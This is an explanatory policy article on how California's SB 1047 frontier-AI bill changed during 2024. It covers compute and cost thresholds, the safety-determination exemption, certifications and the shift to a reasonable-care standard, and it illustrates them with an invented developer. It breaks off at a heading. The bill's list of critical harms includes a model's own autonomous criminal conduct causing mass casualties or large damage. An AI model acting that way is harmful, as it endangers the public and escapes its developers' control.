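# How California's SB 1047 changed in 2024: safety determinations, compliance certifications and their enforcement

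## The bill and its twelve texts

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required companies that trained such models to assess whether the models could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon attack, and to keep a written plan for preventing one. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and both houses of the Legislature passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

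In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that promote it are its sponsors. Wiener's bill had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors. The main opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

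The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but the official history, which the tracking site BillSponsor (2024) reproduces, has 48–16, a difference of one member's vote. Because the Assembly had changed a Senate bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it concurred on 29 August by 30 to 9. It had passed the earlier text in May by 32 to 1.

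Besides regulating developers, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and it would have barred retaliation against employees who reported violations. It also included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. These provisions lasted in some form from the first text to the last. Much of the rewriting changed developers' duties and how the state would enforce them.

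### Which models, which companies, which harms

A company had duties as a developer only if its model was a *covered model*. The introduced text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (the elementary calculations used to measure computing power), or one of similar performance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the bill quoted Wiener's reason for the number, which was that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations and showed warning signs without yet being dangerous, so testing should begin with the next size up. By that estimate, no existing model met the computing test in April 2024, although the committee named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of the "frontier models"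 on which the bill focused.

The bill included the performance test because training was becoming more efficient, and a fixed number of operations might soon miss dangerous models. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce objected that any such threshold would be out of date within a year, and that size was a poor guide to risk because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The committee agreed in part, finding the definition unclear because nobody could say who would choose the benchmarks.

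The text of 5 June replaced the performance test with a cost threshold. A covered model now had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices as reasonably assessed by the developer. The Senate's version would have covered more models as training became more efficient, whereas the new one would cover fewer as computing became cheaper. The change did not address small but dangerous models.

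Suppose an invented company, Larkmoor, trains one model from scratch in 2026 with 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing. The model is covered under every version of the bill. Its computing is twice the threshold in the February text. The words "in 2024" in that text's definition might have raised a doubt about a 2026 run, but the model would have met the performance test anyway. From June the model also exceeds the price threshold, by $50 million. A rival that pays the same rate, 75 cents per 10^18 operations, and trains with 1.2 × 10^26 operations spends $90 million. Its model was covered in April but fell outside the bill on 5 June.

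The final, enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept both tests and would have adjusted the dollar figure for inflation each year from 2026. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the number of operations by regulation, so in theory it could have raised the line above Larkmoor's model. It could not have changed the $100 million floor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed in its analysis of the bill that this protected smaller firms, because only new legislation could lower the floor.

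In February, *developer* meant any person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with exceptions for cloud platforms, end users and companies that build applications on other people's models. From 20 June it meant the person who performs the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tunes one (trains it further on new data) on a large enough scale. Suppose a customer fine-tunes Larkmoor's model with 4 × 10^25 operations. Under the 5 June text, the result still counted only as a derivative of Larkmoor's model, because the customer had used less than a quarter of the original computing. The 20 June text set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, which made the customer a developer with duties of its own. The enrolled text also required a fine-tuning cost above $10 million, which this customer meets, having spent $30 million at Larkmoor's rate.

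In the early texts, the thing to look for in a covered model was a *hazardous capability*. This was the capability to be used to enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. The February list had four entries:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million or more in damage;
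- autonomous conduct by a model that is equally costly and would break the Penal Code if a human did the same;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. At this stage, *critical harm* just meant a harm on the list.

From 20 June the drafters dropped hazardous capability and based the duties on the risk of critical harm itself. In the enrolled text a critical harm is one that a covered model, or a derivative of it, causes or "materially enables". The four entries are still recognisable, but mass casualties now count alongside the $500 million in the entries on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, and autonomous conduct must amount to a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably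 find elsewhere is excluded. Neither the February nor the enrolled definition has a number for mass casualties. In February, Larkmoor would have had to ask what its model could do in the hands of experts trying to make it dangerous. By August it would have had to ask whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and it could have taken its safeguards into account.

The definition of the *safety and security protocol* changed less than its required contents. Throughout, the protocol was a set of documented technical and organisational procedures for managing the risks of a covered model over its whole life, and developers had to comply with it to train or operate the model or give outsiders access to it. In February the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. In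 the enrolled text it had to set out how the developer would meet a duty of reasonable care.

### How a California bill changes, and when

BillSponsor and LegiScan (2024), another tracking site, list the same twelve texts: the introduced bill, ten amended versions and the enrolled bill. Wiener, the bill's author, amended it four times without a vote on the merits, each time before a committee hearing. Committees made their approval conditional on changes five times, with the motion "do pass as amended". The Assembly amended the bill once on the floor, on 22 August.

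Two dates circulate for the same change because a committee's vote does not itself alter the bill. The bill returns to the floor, the house adopts the amendments at second reading, and the new text is dated that day. The Assembly privacy committee heard SB 1047 on 18 June and approved it 8 to 0, its report reached the floor on 19 June, and the amended text is dated 20 June. The committee's analysis carries the hearing date and describes the bill "as proposed to be amended", so readers can easily mistake it for an account of the 5 June text then in print. The Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 on 15 August, the day the changes became public, and the amended text followed on 19 August. Campus Technology, in *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), expected a floor vote on 20 August. The bill only had its second reading that day, and the Assembly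 amended it once more before passing it on 28 August.

| Text (2024) | Stage | Determination, certification, office or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, introduced | Senate | Developers must decide before training whether they can make a "positive safety determination"; certifications go to a new Frontier Model Division |
| 20 March | Author's amendments before Senate Judiciary hearing of 2 April | A good-faith error in a determination becomes excusable if the developer reports it in time and stops operating the model |
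| 8 April | After Senate Judiciary vote of 2 April | Determination unchanged; "in 2024" disappears from the computing test |
| 16 April | Author's amendments before Senate Governmental Organization hearing of 23 April | "Limited duty exemption" replaces "positive safety determination"; two more certifications come under penalty of perjury |
| 30 April | Author's amendments before Senate Appropriations hearing of 6 May | Exemption and annual certification as on 16 April |
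| 16 May | After Senate Appropriations vote of the same day | Exemption and annual certification as on 16 April |
| 5 June | Author's amendments before Assembly Privacy hearing of 18 June | Standard for the exemption becomes "reasonable assurance" |
| 20 June | After Assembly Privacy vote of 18 June | Exemption disappears; a Board of Frontier Models now supervises the Division |
| 3 July | After Assembly Judiciary vote of 2 July | Division and certification still in place |
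| 19 August | After Assembly Appropriations vote of 15 August | Division disappears; certification becomes a statement to the Attorney General without the perjury clause; main civil penalty requires harm or imminent risk |
| 22 August | Assembly floor amendments | Wording that both houses passed; still no Division or perjury clause |
| 3 September, enrolled | After Senate concurrence of 29 August | Same wording, in the copy for the Governor |

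The entries for 30 April and 16 May are based on a comparison of the 16 April and 5 June texts. The 5 June text shows deleted and new words side by side, and the words deleted from the definition of the exemption are those of the 16 April text. The summary of the annual certification at the head of the bill is also the same in both texts.

The California Legislature's texts of February and 8 April used the term "positive safety determination". The text of 16 April replaced it with "limited duty exemption" but kept almost all of the old definition. Accounts of the bill often mistakenly attribute the newer term to the February text. The 16 April text also made the determination optional by changing "shall determine" to "may determine". Developers had previously been required to determine before training whether a model qualified, but those that preferred to carry the full duties could now skip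 the question.

The first three texts therefore contain the determination, and the next four contain the exemption. The last five, including the one Newsom vetoed, contain neither, and under them Larkmoor could not have used a certification to avoid the developer's duties.

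## The safety determination and the exemption it gave

From 7 February to 20 June 2024, the bill exempted a developer from most of its duties if the developer determined that its own model was safe. No one else had to approve the determination. The developer sent the Frontier Model Division a certification giving its reasons, and could then train and release the model much as it would have without the bill.

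SB 1047's February text called this finding a positive safety determination. A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its covered model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and account for what others might do to the model after training, including training it further, giving it access to tools or new data, combining it with other software, and removing its safeguards. A developer therefore had to judge its model by the most dangerous version others could make of it, and could not rely on having trained it to refuse dangerous requests, because someone might train the refusals away. The procedure did not cover copies and adaptations of an existing model, which the text called derivative models.

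### The question before training

Before it began training, the developer had to determine whether it could make the finding, incorporating all "covered guidance". In February that meant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a federal agency) and from the Division, the practices of comparable developers, practices that experts in universities or nonprofits commonly recognised as good, and the standards of standard-setting organisations. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody yet knew what would qualify as a best practice or a standard-setting organisation, and wanted the state to wait until the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, had finished its own work. Wiener answered that the definition was open on purpose because the field would keep changing. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which recorded this exchange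 in its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the language arguably too vague. The California Legislature's text of 16 April dropped the academic experts and the standard-setting organisations, and kept only guidance and practices relevant to the safety risks of models that may possess hazardous capabilities.

The February text offered developers one concrete way to make the finding at this stage. They could make it if the planned model would perform worse on all relevant benchmarks (standard tests of general ability) than a model that counted as safe. That model could be a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model with a positive safety determination. By 16 April, the bill also required the planned model to have no greater general capability than the comparison model.

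Comparison with a non-covered model would have helped few developers. A model covered because of its performance could hardly score below one the bill did not cover. That left developers who used a great deal of computing to train a model they expected to be weak. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on the bill, suggests two possible cases, a model trained mostly on a narrow domain and one trained by a much less efficient method than the best of 2024, but predicts that such cases would be rare.

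Comparison with another exempt model would have mattered more. Once one developer had made the determination for a given level of capability, anyone training a weaker model could have relied on it, so in principle only organisations with the most powerful models would have had to make the case from scratch. *Thoughts on SB 1047* calls this a reasonable approach, given that much of the worry is about not knowing when hazardous capabilities will appear. The Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill would entrench incumbents because it treated models built on theirs more leniently than new ones. But a newcomer somewhat behind the frontier could have relied on an incumbent's determination.

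But it would have had to know of the finding. The February text required the Division to publish summaries of the annual certifications, which came only from developers without a determination, but did not require it to publish the determinations themselves. Benchmarks of general ability are also a poor guide to specific dangers. A model could score below another on every benchmark and still be better at designing pathogens, for example, if its developer had trained it on relevant data.

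Larkmoor's planned model, at 2 × 10^26 operations, would almost certainly outperform every non-covered model, so Larkmoor needs to compare it with a covered one. Suppose that a larger competitor has trained a model with 6 × 10^26 operations, tested it and made a determination. Larkmoor predicts from small trial runs that its own model will score lower on every relevant benchmark, and makes its determination by comparison. If it hopes to beat the competitor on even one of those benchmarks, such as a test of writing software, it cannot use this route, because the text required lower performance on all of them.

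If no competitor has made a determination, Larkmoor could still use the general standard. The bill did not make comparison the only method, so Larkmoor could argue directly from its trial runs that the full model would be harmless. That argument would probably fail. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought most developers would likely be unable to make the finding before training, given the models' power and potential.

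### The second chance after training

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it met the bill's requirements for training. After training, it had to test the trained model's capabilities thoroughly enough to decide whether it could now make the determination.

The developer had to choose the tests before training, when it wrote its safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify tests and results that would be sufficient to exclude a hazardous capability. It also had to describe in detail how the testing procedure took account of fine-tuning and other changes by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities, how it allowed for a margin of safety, and how third parties could replicate it. If the results were good enough, the developer made the determination and sent the Division the basis for it, the methods and the results.

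Larkmoor would be more likely to take this route. It trains the model under the full set of duties, then hands it to experts who remove its refusals, train it further on technical material and connect it to software tools. Suppose people using the altered model do no better on biological weapons tasks than people with ordinary research sources. That counts in Larkmoor's favour, since the model adds little to what they could do without it. Suppose also that the altered model finds weaknesses in a simulated power grid but cannot complete a cyberattack. Larkmoor must then decide whether this is "close" to a hazardous capability, and the bill had no scale for closeness. If it decides the model is close, it makes no determination and stays under the full duties. It can still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remains.

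The dollar threshold would have made such testing harder. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that $500 million in damage would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It recommended removing the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but the amounts stayed in the bill. Under the institute's proposal, Larkmoor's testers could have asked whether the model helped attack a power grid without also having to estimate the blackout's damage in dollars.

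The switch from "shall determine" to "may determine" on 16 April applied only to the determination made before training. Developers without an exemption still had to test their models after training, so a developer that skipped the earlier determination would have had to address the same question once its model was finished.

### What the finding spared a developer

The February text imposed the following duties on a developer with a determination and on one without.

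| Stage | No determination | Positive safety determination |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Cybersecurity protections, ability to shut the model down, covered guidance, safety and security protocol; no training if an unreasonable risk remains | Certification of the finding |
| After training | Capability testing | None |
| Before release | Safeguards against critical harm, requirements for developers of derivative models; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | None |
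| Every year | Review of the protocol, certification of compliance | None |
| Throughout | Periodic re-evaluation, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | The same |

The exemption was thus nearly complete, though slightly less so than its critics implied. The duties to re-evaluate models and report incidents applied to covered models generally, including exempt ones, as did the rules on published prices and on employees who report violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by contrast, describes exempt models as not subject to any of the downstream requirements. The duty to report did become narrower for exempt models. By 16 April, theft of an exempt model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) no longer counted as a reportable incident, and neither did a failure of the controls on the model.

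### Mistaken findings

An unreasonable determination did not exempt a developer. Under the February text, a determination was unreasonable if the developer failed to take into account reasonably foreseeable risks, or weaknesses in its testing, that led to an inaccurate result. A developer that relied on such a determination and trained its model without the protections would seem to have been in breach from the first day of training.

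The text also specified that a risk was foreseeable if, by the time the developer released its model, the risk had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Division, or an independent testing or standards body that the Institute or the Division cited. This rule was hard on developers because release could come many months after a finding made before training, and because the other developer did not have to have published what it knew. If a competitor discovered in July 2026 that models of Larkmoor's type could be made to plan attacks on water systems, and kept the discovery to itself, Larkmoor's January finding could become unreasonable by the time it released its model in October.

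Wiener's amendments of 20 March softened this with a clause on good-faith errors. A developer that made such an error would count as complying with the determination rules if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties for models without a determination. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that another part of the bill still denied any relief for an unreasonable determination, but did not explain how the two provisions fitted together. The text of 16 April resolved this by stating that a determination resulting from a good-faith error was not unreasonable if the developer reported the error under the clause.

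The clause was narrow in two ways. The 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer discovered the mistake. If Larkmoor finishes training on 1 September, it has until 1 October to report. If it notices a flaw on 15 October, after an outside researcher has found a way around its tests, the clause does not apply, however honest the original mistake was. The clause also covered only errors in the finding made before training, when a developer had the least information. The subdivision on testing after training had no such clause.

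### The catch-22 objection

The coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer can learn whether a model is dangerous only by training it in a controlled environment and testing it, yet the bill forbade training until the developer had made the determination. The coalition said this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and prevented them "from training frontier models altogether".

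The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the argument based on the bill's text. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination, but it did not have to make one. If it could not, it could go ahead once it had put the protections and the protocol in place. The committee was right, because one subdivision of the bill listed what a developer had to do before training a model without such a determination, and that list would have had no purpose if the training were forbidden.

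After 16 April the objection was even weaker, because developers no longer had to consider the question before training. The Chamber nevertheless repeated it in June, replacing the old term with "limited duty exemption" but still claiming that a developer "cannot train a model until such a determination is made", which by then was wrong about the bill in two ways.

A narrower version of the objection holds. If a model had no exemption, its developer had to refrain from starting training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The developer therefore did have to judge a model before it existed, and could not avoid this by accepting more duties. But the judgement was about the risk that remained after precautions, and a protocol could rely on safeguards as well as on the absence of a hazardous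 capability. Larkmoor could have trained a model that it expected to be dangerous, provided that it kept the weights secure, limited access and could shut the model down. The clause may also have been weaker than a ban. The Assembly privacy committee noted, about the parallel clause on release, that to "refrain" is to keep oneself from doing something, and that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best.

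The Chamber's doubts about the exemption itself were better founded. A frontier developer had no stronger model to point to, so a safety determination before training was nearly useless to it. The Senate committee came close to conceding this when it predicted that most developers would be unable to make the determination. This suggests that the exemption would rarely have been available before training, but not that frontier training would have stopped.

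### Abolition in June

On 18 June, the Assembly privacy committee approved the bill on condition that the exemption be removed. One of its two reasons was that the bill "confusingly" had developers assess a model before it had been trained, "that is, before it exists". The committee quoted the Chamber's letter to explain why this put developers in an impossible position. It did not mention the Senate committee's answer or discuss the testing after training, when the model would exist. The assessment before training was already optional, so the committee could have met this concern by deleting only that stage and keeping the exemption that followed testing.

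Only the committee's other reason supports abolishing the exemption entirely. The committee wrote that the bill rested on the idea that advanced models above a certain amount of computing are inherently risky, and that it made little sense to exempt some of them altogether. After the amendment, everyone who trained a covered model would have to set up a governance programme and carry out a basic risk assessment.

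This is a fair point about consistency, but the committee's analysis weakens it a little. A few paragraphs earlier, the committee accepts that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that in five years it may make no sense to test them rigorously while much larger ones exist. Its remedy was to let the Division change the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. It preferred to have a public body exempt harmless models as a class rather than have each developer exempt its own.

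Perhaps the more important difference was who made the decision. The committee described the exemption as a way for developers "to self-certify" that their models had no harmful capabilities. The Future of Life Institute had already recommended independent audits of safety protocols to the Senate committee, saying that large technology companies should not be grading their own homework. That criticism applies more to an exemption a company gives itself than to an audit, because the exemption removes the duties that might have revealed the company's mistake.

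By June the exemption was also badly drafted, though the committee did not say so. The comparison route still depended on the benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model, but the 5 June text had removed the performance test from that definition, and with it any mention of benchmarks. The definition of a hazardous capability was also now circular. It turned on what would be difficult to do without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", but a developer could not tell which models qualified without first knowing which capabilities were hazardous.

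Some people who thought the bill was sound did not welcome the end of the exemption. The argument against ending it is that this made compliance notably more expensive without making anybody safer. A company well behind the frontier could previously claim the exemption before training. Without it, the company had to write and implement a protocol, secure the model, build in a shutdown capability and file certifications for a model that nobody seriously expected to be dangerous. The same amendments raised the cost further by requiring every developer of a covered model to obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor from 1 January 2028.

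This argument applies to companies like Larkmoor, whose larger competitor is already exempt. Larkmoor could have relied on the competitor's finding under the 5 June text, as far as the broken cross-reference allowed, but under the 20 June text it has the same duties as the competitor.

One reply is the committee's view that the requirements were not onerous, broadly matched procedures these developers already claimed to follow, and applied only to models costing more than $100 million in computing. Another is that a developer could still benefit from having a harmless model. Before release it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and if the assessment showed that it was not, "reasonable safeguards" would presumably require little. The cost threshold would also have exempted some later developers over time. If the price of computing fell by a third,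 a training run identical to Larkmoor's would cost exactly $100 million and would no longer be covered, leaving aside the adjustment for inflation.

These replies suggest that the drawbacks of abolishing the exemption were smaller than they seemed, but some remain. Whether abolition was still worthwhile depends on how often developers would have been wrong about their own models. It achieved very little if their findings of harmlessness were nearly always correct, but if they were wrong even occasionally, the extra duties would have applied to exactly the models whose dangers had escaped notice. There is no record to settle this, because the bill never became law and no developer ever made a determination under it.

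The committee closed another exemption at the same time, one that had required no safety determination. Under the 5 June text, derivative models were exempt from most of the bill, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative model no matter who held it. A developer could therefore train a model, copy it to different hardware and treat the copy as exempt from most duties. The 20 June text made developers responsible for the derivatives they controlled.

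### Three standards

The exemption's standard changed once before the exemption disappeared. The standard for developers' duties changed again in August, to "reasonable care". The exemption no longer existed by then, so this change did not loosen the test for it.

The February version of the bill required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, both to make the determination and to show that the tests in its protocol were adequate. The bill did not define the phrase. On its ordinary meaning, a developer could not make the finding if the evidence was unclear, though the word "reasonably" presumably ruled out far-fetched possibilities. Chamber of Progress complained to the Senate committee that the bill would force developers to guard against every conceivable harm, a complaint that applied most strongly to this wording. The committee worried that reasonableness,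 a common standard in tort law (civil liability for injuries), appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that the bill became hard to interpret. It wanted concrete benchmarks, so that developers would know what to do and prosecutors could hold them to it. Wiener promised to keep working on the balance.

The text of 5 June replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance", so the Senate had passed the bill on 21 May with the older standard. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a policy tracker's entry on the Senate vote, also quotes the older phrase, but it follows the official summary's wording so closely that it may have copied an earlier version.

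The new standard was lower. A developer now had to provide reasonable assurance that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to possessing one, and the bill added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Auditors use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the drafters seem to have wanted something similar. The February text had already required the protocol to provide reasonable assurance, so the June wording gave the exemption and the protocol a common standard. The change did not satisfy the Chamber, whose letter repeated the catch-22 argument with the new phrase in place of the old. That is understandable, because the Chamber objected to when the developer had to meet the standard, and the timing had not changed.

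Two weeks later the exemption was gone. Developers had previously needed to provide reasonable assurance only if they wanted the exemption, but from 20 June every developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The amendments also replaced the duty to refrain from training, which had been the remaining ground for the catch-22 objection, with a duty to implement other reasonable measures against such risks. The prohibition now applied later, when a developer wanted to use or release the model.

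In August the drafters replaced reasonable assurance with a duty to take *reasonable care*, the ordinary standard of negligence. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee had listed as existing law in April, already makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Under this standard, a court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. It considers how likely and serious the harm was and what precautions were available, and it may treat industry custom as evidence without being bound by it. The enrolled text listed some considerations for judging a developer's care.

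Assurance concerns the result and care concerns conduct, so a developer might do everything a careful company would do and still be unable to give much assurance about a model that nobody understands well. Under the June text, its protocol would have been inadequate. Under the August text, it would probably have met its duty, though the separate prohibition on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would still have applied. The change gave developers a familiar test with a long history of court decisions. But the bill no longer required that somebody be able to vouch for the model, and part of what remained was a duty that the general law already imposed on anyone whose carelessness injures another. The new bill contributed more by requiring developers to put their precautions in writing in advance.

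The three versions of the bill would have treated the same test results differently. Suppose Larkmoor's experts run 20 tests on the altered model. Nineteen show no dangerous ability, and one, on attacks against industrial control systems, is inconclusive. Under the February version, Larkmoor could hardly have excluded the possibility of a hazardous capability, and would have had to resolve the last test or go without a determination. Under the 5 June version, it might have claimed the exemption if it could explain why it was reasonably assured despite the unclear result. The enrolled text did not offer this exemption, and the unclear result would have mattered mainly for whether Larkmoor repeated the test, limited access to the model in the meantime, or released it anyway.

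## The certifications developers had to file

The state would have learned how developers met the bill's standards mainly from documents the developers wrote and submitted. The February version had three certifications, and a developer's view of its own model determined which of them it filed. The enrolled bill required every developer of a covered model to submit the same kind of statement, and it also required a report from an outside auditor.

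### Three certifications in February

Under the California Legislature's February text, the certification of a positive safety determination made before training only had to give the Frontier Model Division the basis for the conclusion. Larkmoor, relying on its larger competitor's exempt model, could have written a page or two that named that model, listed the benchmarks and gave the scores it predicted from its trial runs. This pre-training certification was the only one in the February text made under penalty of perjury.

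The certification that followed testing was longer. Besides giving the basis, methods and results, the developer had to certify compliance with the whole section on developers' duties, so the certification also covered the precautions taken during training.

Its deadline was poorly worded. The developer had to file "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after initiating" commercial, public or widespread use of the model. If both periods ran from release, the 90-day limit had no effect, because the 30 days always ended first. The drafters more likely meant 90 days from the determination or 30 days from release, whichever came first, since the sentence begins with the developer making the determination. The difference would have mattered to a developer that held back a finished model. Suppose Larkmoor makes its determination on 30 September 2026 and releases the model on 1 March 2027. If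 both periods run from release, it has until 31 March 2027 to file. If the 90 days run from the determination, it must file by 29 December 2026, two months before the release. The wording was still in the text of 5 June, and the amendments of 20 June deleted the whole provision.

Developers without a determination had to certify their compliance every year. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign the certification, and the Division would set its format and date. The officer had to describe the nature and magnitude of the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, and report the outcome of the capability testing. The officer also had to assess the risk that following the company's safety and security protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. The Division could ask for any other useful information.

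The assessment of the protocol would probably have been the hardest part to write. No protocol is perfect, so an honest officer would have had to admit some risk, but the company could not lawfully release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A candid answer would have shown the Division the protocol's weaknesses and given future plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of them, so companies had a reason to be vague.

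The February text did not specify who had to sign either of the certifications that claimed a safety determination. Any employee could therefore sign for a company to escape most of its duties, while a company that accepted all of them needed a senior officer's signature every year. The text also set no end to the yearly duty, so Larkmoor would apparently have had to certify each year even if it had withdrawn its model from sale or never released it.

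Developers without a determination also had to give the Division a full copy of their protocol before training, and an updated copy within 10 business days of changing it. The February text did not require anyone to publish a protocol.

The California Legislature's text of 16 April kept all three certifications and required developers to make them under penalty of perjury. By 5 June the drafters had also changed who had to file after testing, an improvement that lasted 15 days. Previously, a developer had to file when it found that its model was safe. The new wording required it to file "upon determining if" the exemption applied and to give the basis for its decision. Read literally, this meant that a developer whose model failed the tests had to submit its methods and results too. Under the February wording, the Division would have received Larkmoor's detailed results only if they were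 good, and would have learned of bad ones through the next yearly certification.

### June: the same filings for every developer

With the exemption gone, the filings no longer depended on what a developer had found. The amended text printed at the end of the June analysis by the California Legislature's privacy committee required every developer of a covered model to make two filings. One was due within 30 days of first making the model available for commercial or public use. The other was due every year for as long as the model, or any derivative the developer controlled, remained in use or available. The committee's numbered summary, earlier in the same document, lists only the yearly filing.

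The required signatory for the yearly certification did not change, and the Division still set its format and date. The officer now described possible critical harms instead of hazardous capabilities, and reported the outcome of the developer's required pre-release assessment. The Division could no longer ask for other useful information, so it could not add questions to the form as it learned which information mattered.

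The June text required the officer to describe how he or she had verified the company's compliance. The description had to list the materials reviewed, the testing or other evaluation that supported the certification, and contact information for any third parties the officer had relied on. Under the February text, an officer could have signed after reading only a one-page memo from the safety team, and the Division would have had no way of knowing. Under the June text, the officer would have had to disclose that the memo was the only material reviewed, and the Division could have contacted any outside expert cited in the memo. The June text did not require the officer to review any particular document, however, so an officer who checked very little could still comply by describing that limited review.

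The 30-day certification had far fewer requirements. The developer had to certify compliance with the section under penalty of perjury, but the June text did not specify the certification's contents or who had to sign it, so a single sentence might have been enough. A developer needed only one 30-day certification for a model and its derivatives. If Larkmoor filed for its original model in November and released a version for hospitals in March, it would not have had to file again for the hospital version. But the yearly duty would have continued because of that version, even if Larkmoor had withdrawn the original.

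The June amendments required companies with harmless models to file every year instead of once. But a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it off the market no longer had to certify anything, although it still had to give the Division its protocol before training.

### August: statements to the Attorney General, protocols to the public

The August amendments turned certifications of compliance into statements to the Attorney General, since there would be no Division to receive them. Nathan Calvin explained the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

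The contents of the yearly filing barely changed. The California Legislature's enrolled text still required a signature from the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and the same material on critical harms, the limits of the protocol and the officer's method of verification. One small edit made the statement easier to sign honestly, because it required only "an assessment of" the nature and magnitude of possible harms, where the June text had required the nature and magnitude themselves. The enrolled text also dropped the prescribed format and date without giving the Attorney General the power to set new ones. Each company could have laid out its statement as it liked, which would have made the statements harder to compare.

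The 30-day filing changed more. The enrolled text defined it by reference to the yearly statement, so the two had the same contents and signatory. The deadline could also start earlier. In June, the 30 days started when the developer made the model available for commercial or public use. In the enrolled text, they could also start when the developer used the model for any purpose other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A developer that used its new model to write the company's own software would have had to file within 30 days, even if it never sold access to the model.

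The larger change concerned the protocol. Until August, the bill required the developer to send the Division a full copy but not to publish one. The enrolled text required the developer to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy and send the same copy to the Attorney General. It allowed redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. A developer that materially modified the protocol had 30 days to publish and send the updated version, whereas the earlier texts allowed 10 business days after any modification. The developer had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards.

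Under this arrangement, the public would have seen much more, but the state would have seen less unless it asked. The Attorney General would have been entitled to the unredacted protocol on request, but would first have had to suspect that a redaction hid something important. Calvin responded that the audits would help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately. The enrolled text supports this, because it required auditors to have access to unredacted material and to assess compliance with the whole section, including the rule on redactions. But the developer would also have redacted the auditor's report before publishing it, so the public could not have known whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or a criticism of earlier redactions. The Attorney General could have found out by requesting the unredacted protocol and audit report.

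The duty to publish was on the list of things a developer had to do before it began training. If Larkmoor had to publish before training, its competitors would have learned that it was about to train a covered model. The duty's place on the list does not settle the timing, because the same list included an annual review of the protocol, which a developer could hardly complete before training.

Protocols published under the enrolled text would have contained less about testing than those the Division would have received under the June text. The June text required a protocol to identify the specific tests and results that would provide reasonable assurance. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative and that developers might not be able to specify their tests in advance. The enrolled text therefore required the protocol to identify a testing procedure, and required the developer to record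 the specific tests and results before release. The records had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing, but the developer kept them.

The bill did not require anyone to publish the statements of compliance. It exempted the protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies, but it did not exempt the statements. A journalist could therefore have requested Larkmoor's statement, including its officer's view of how the protocol might fail, and the Attorney General would have needed some other ground for withholding it. The drafters may have overlooked this, since the statement was at least as sensitive as the documents they protected.

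### The outside check

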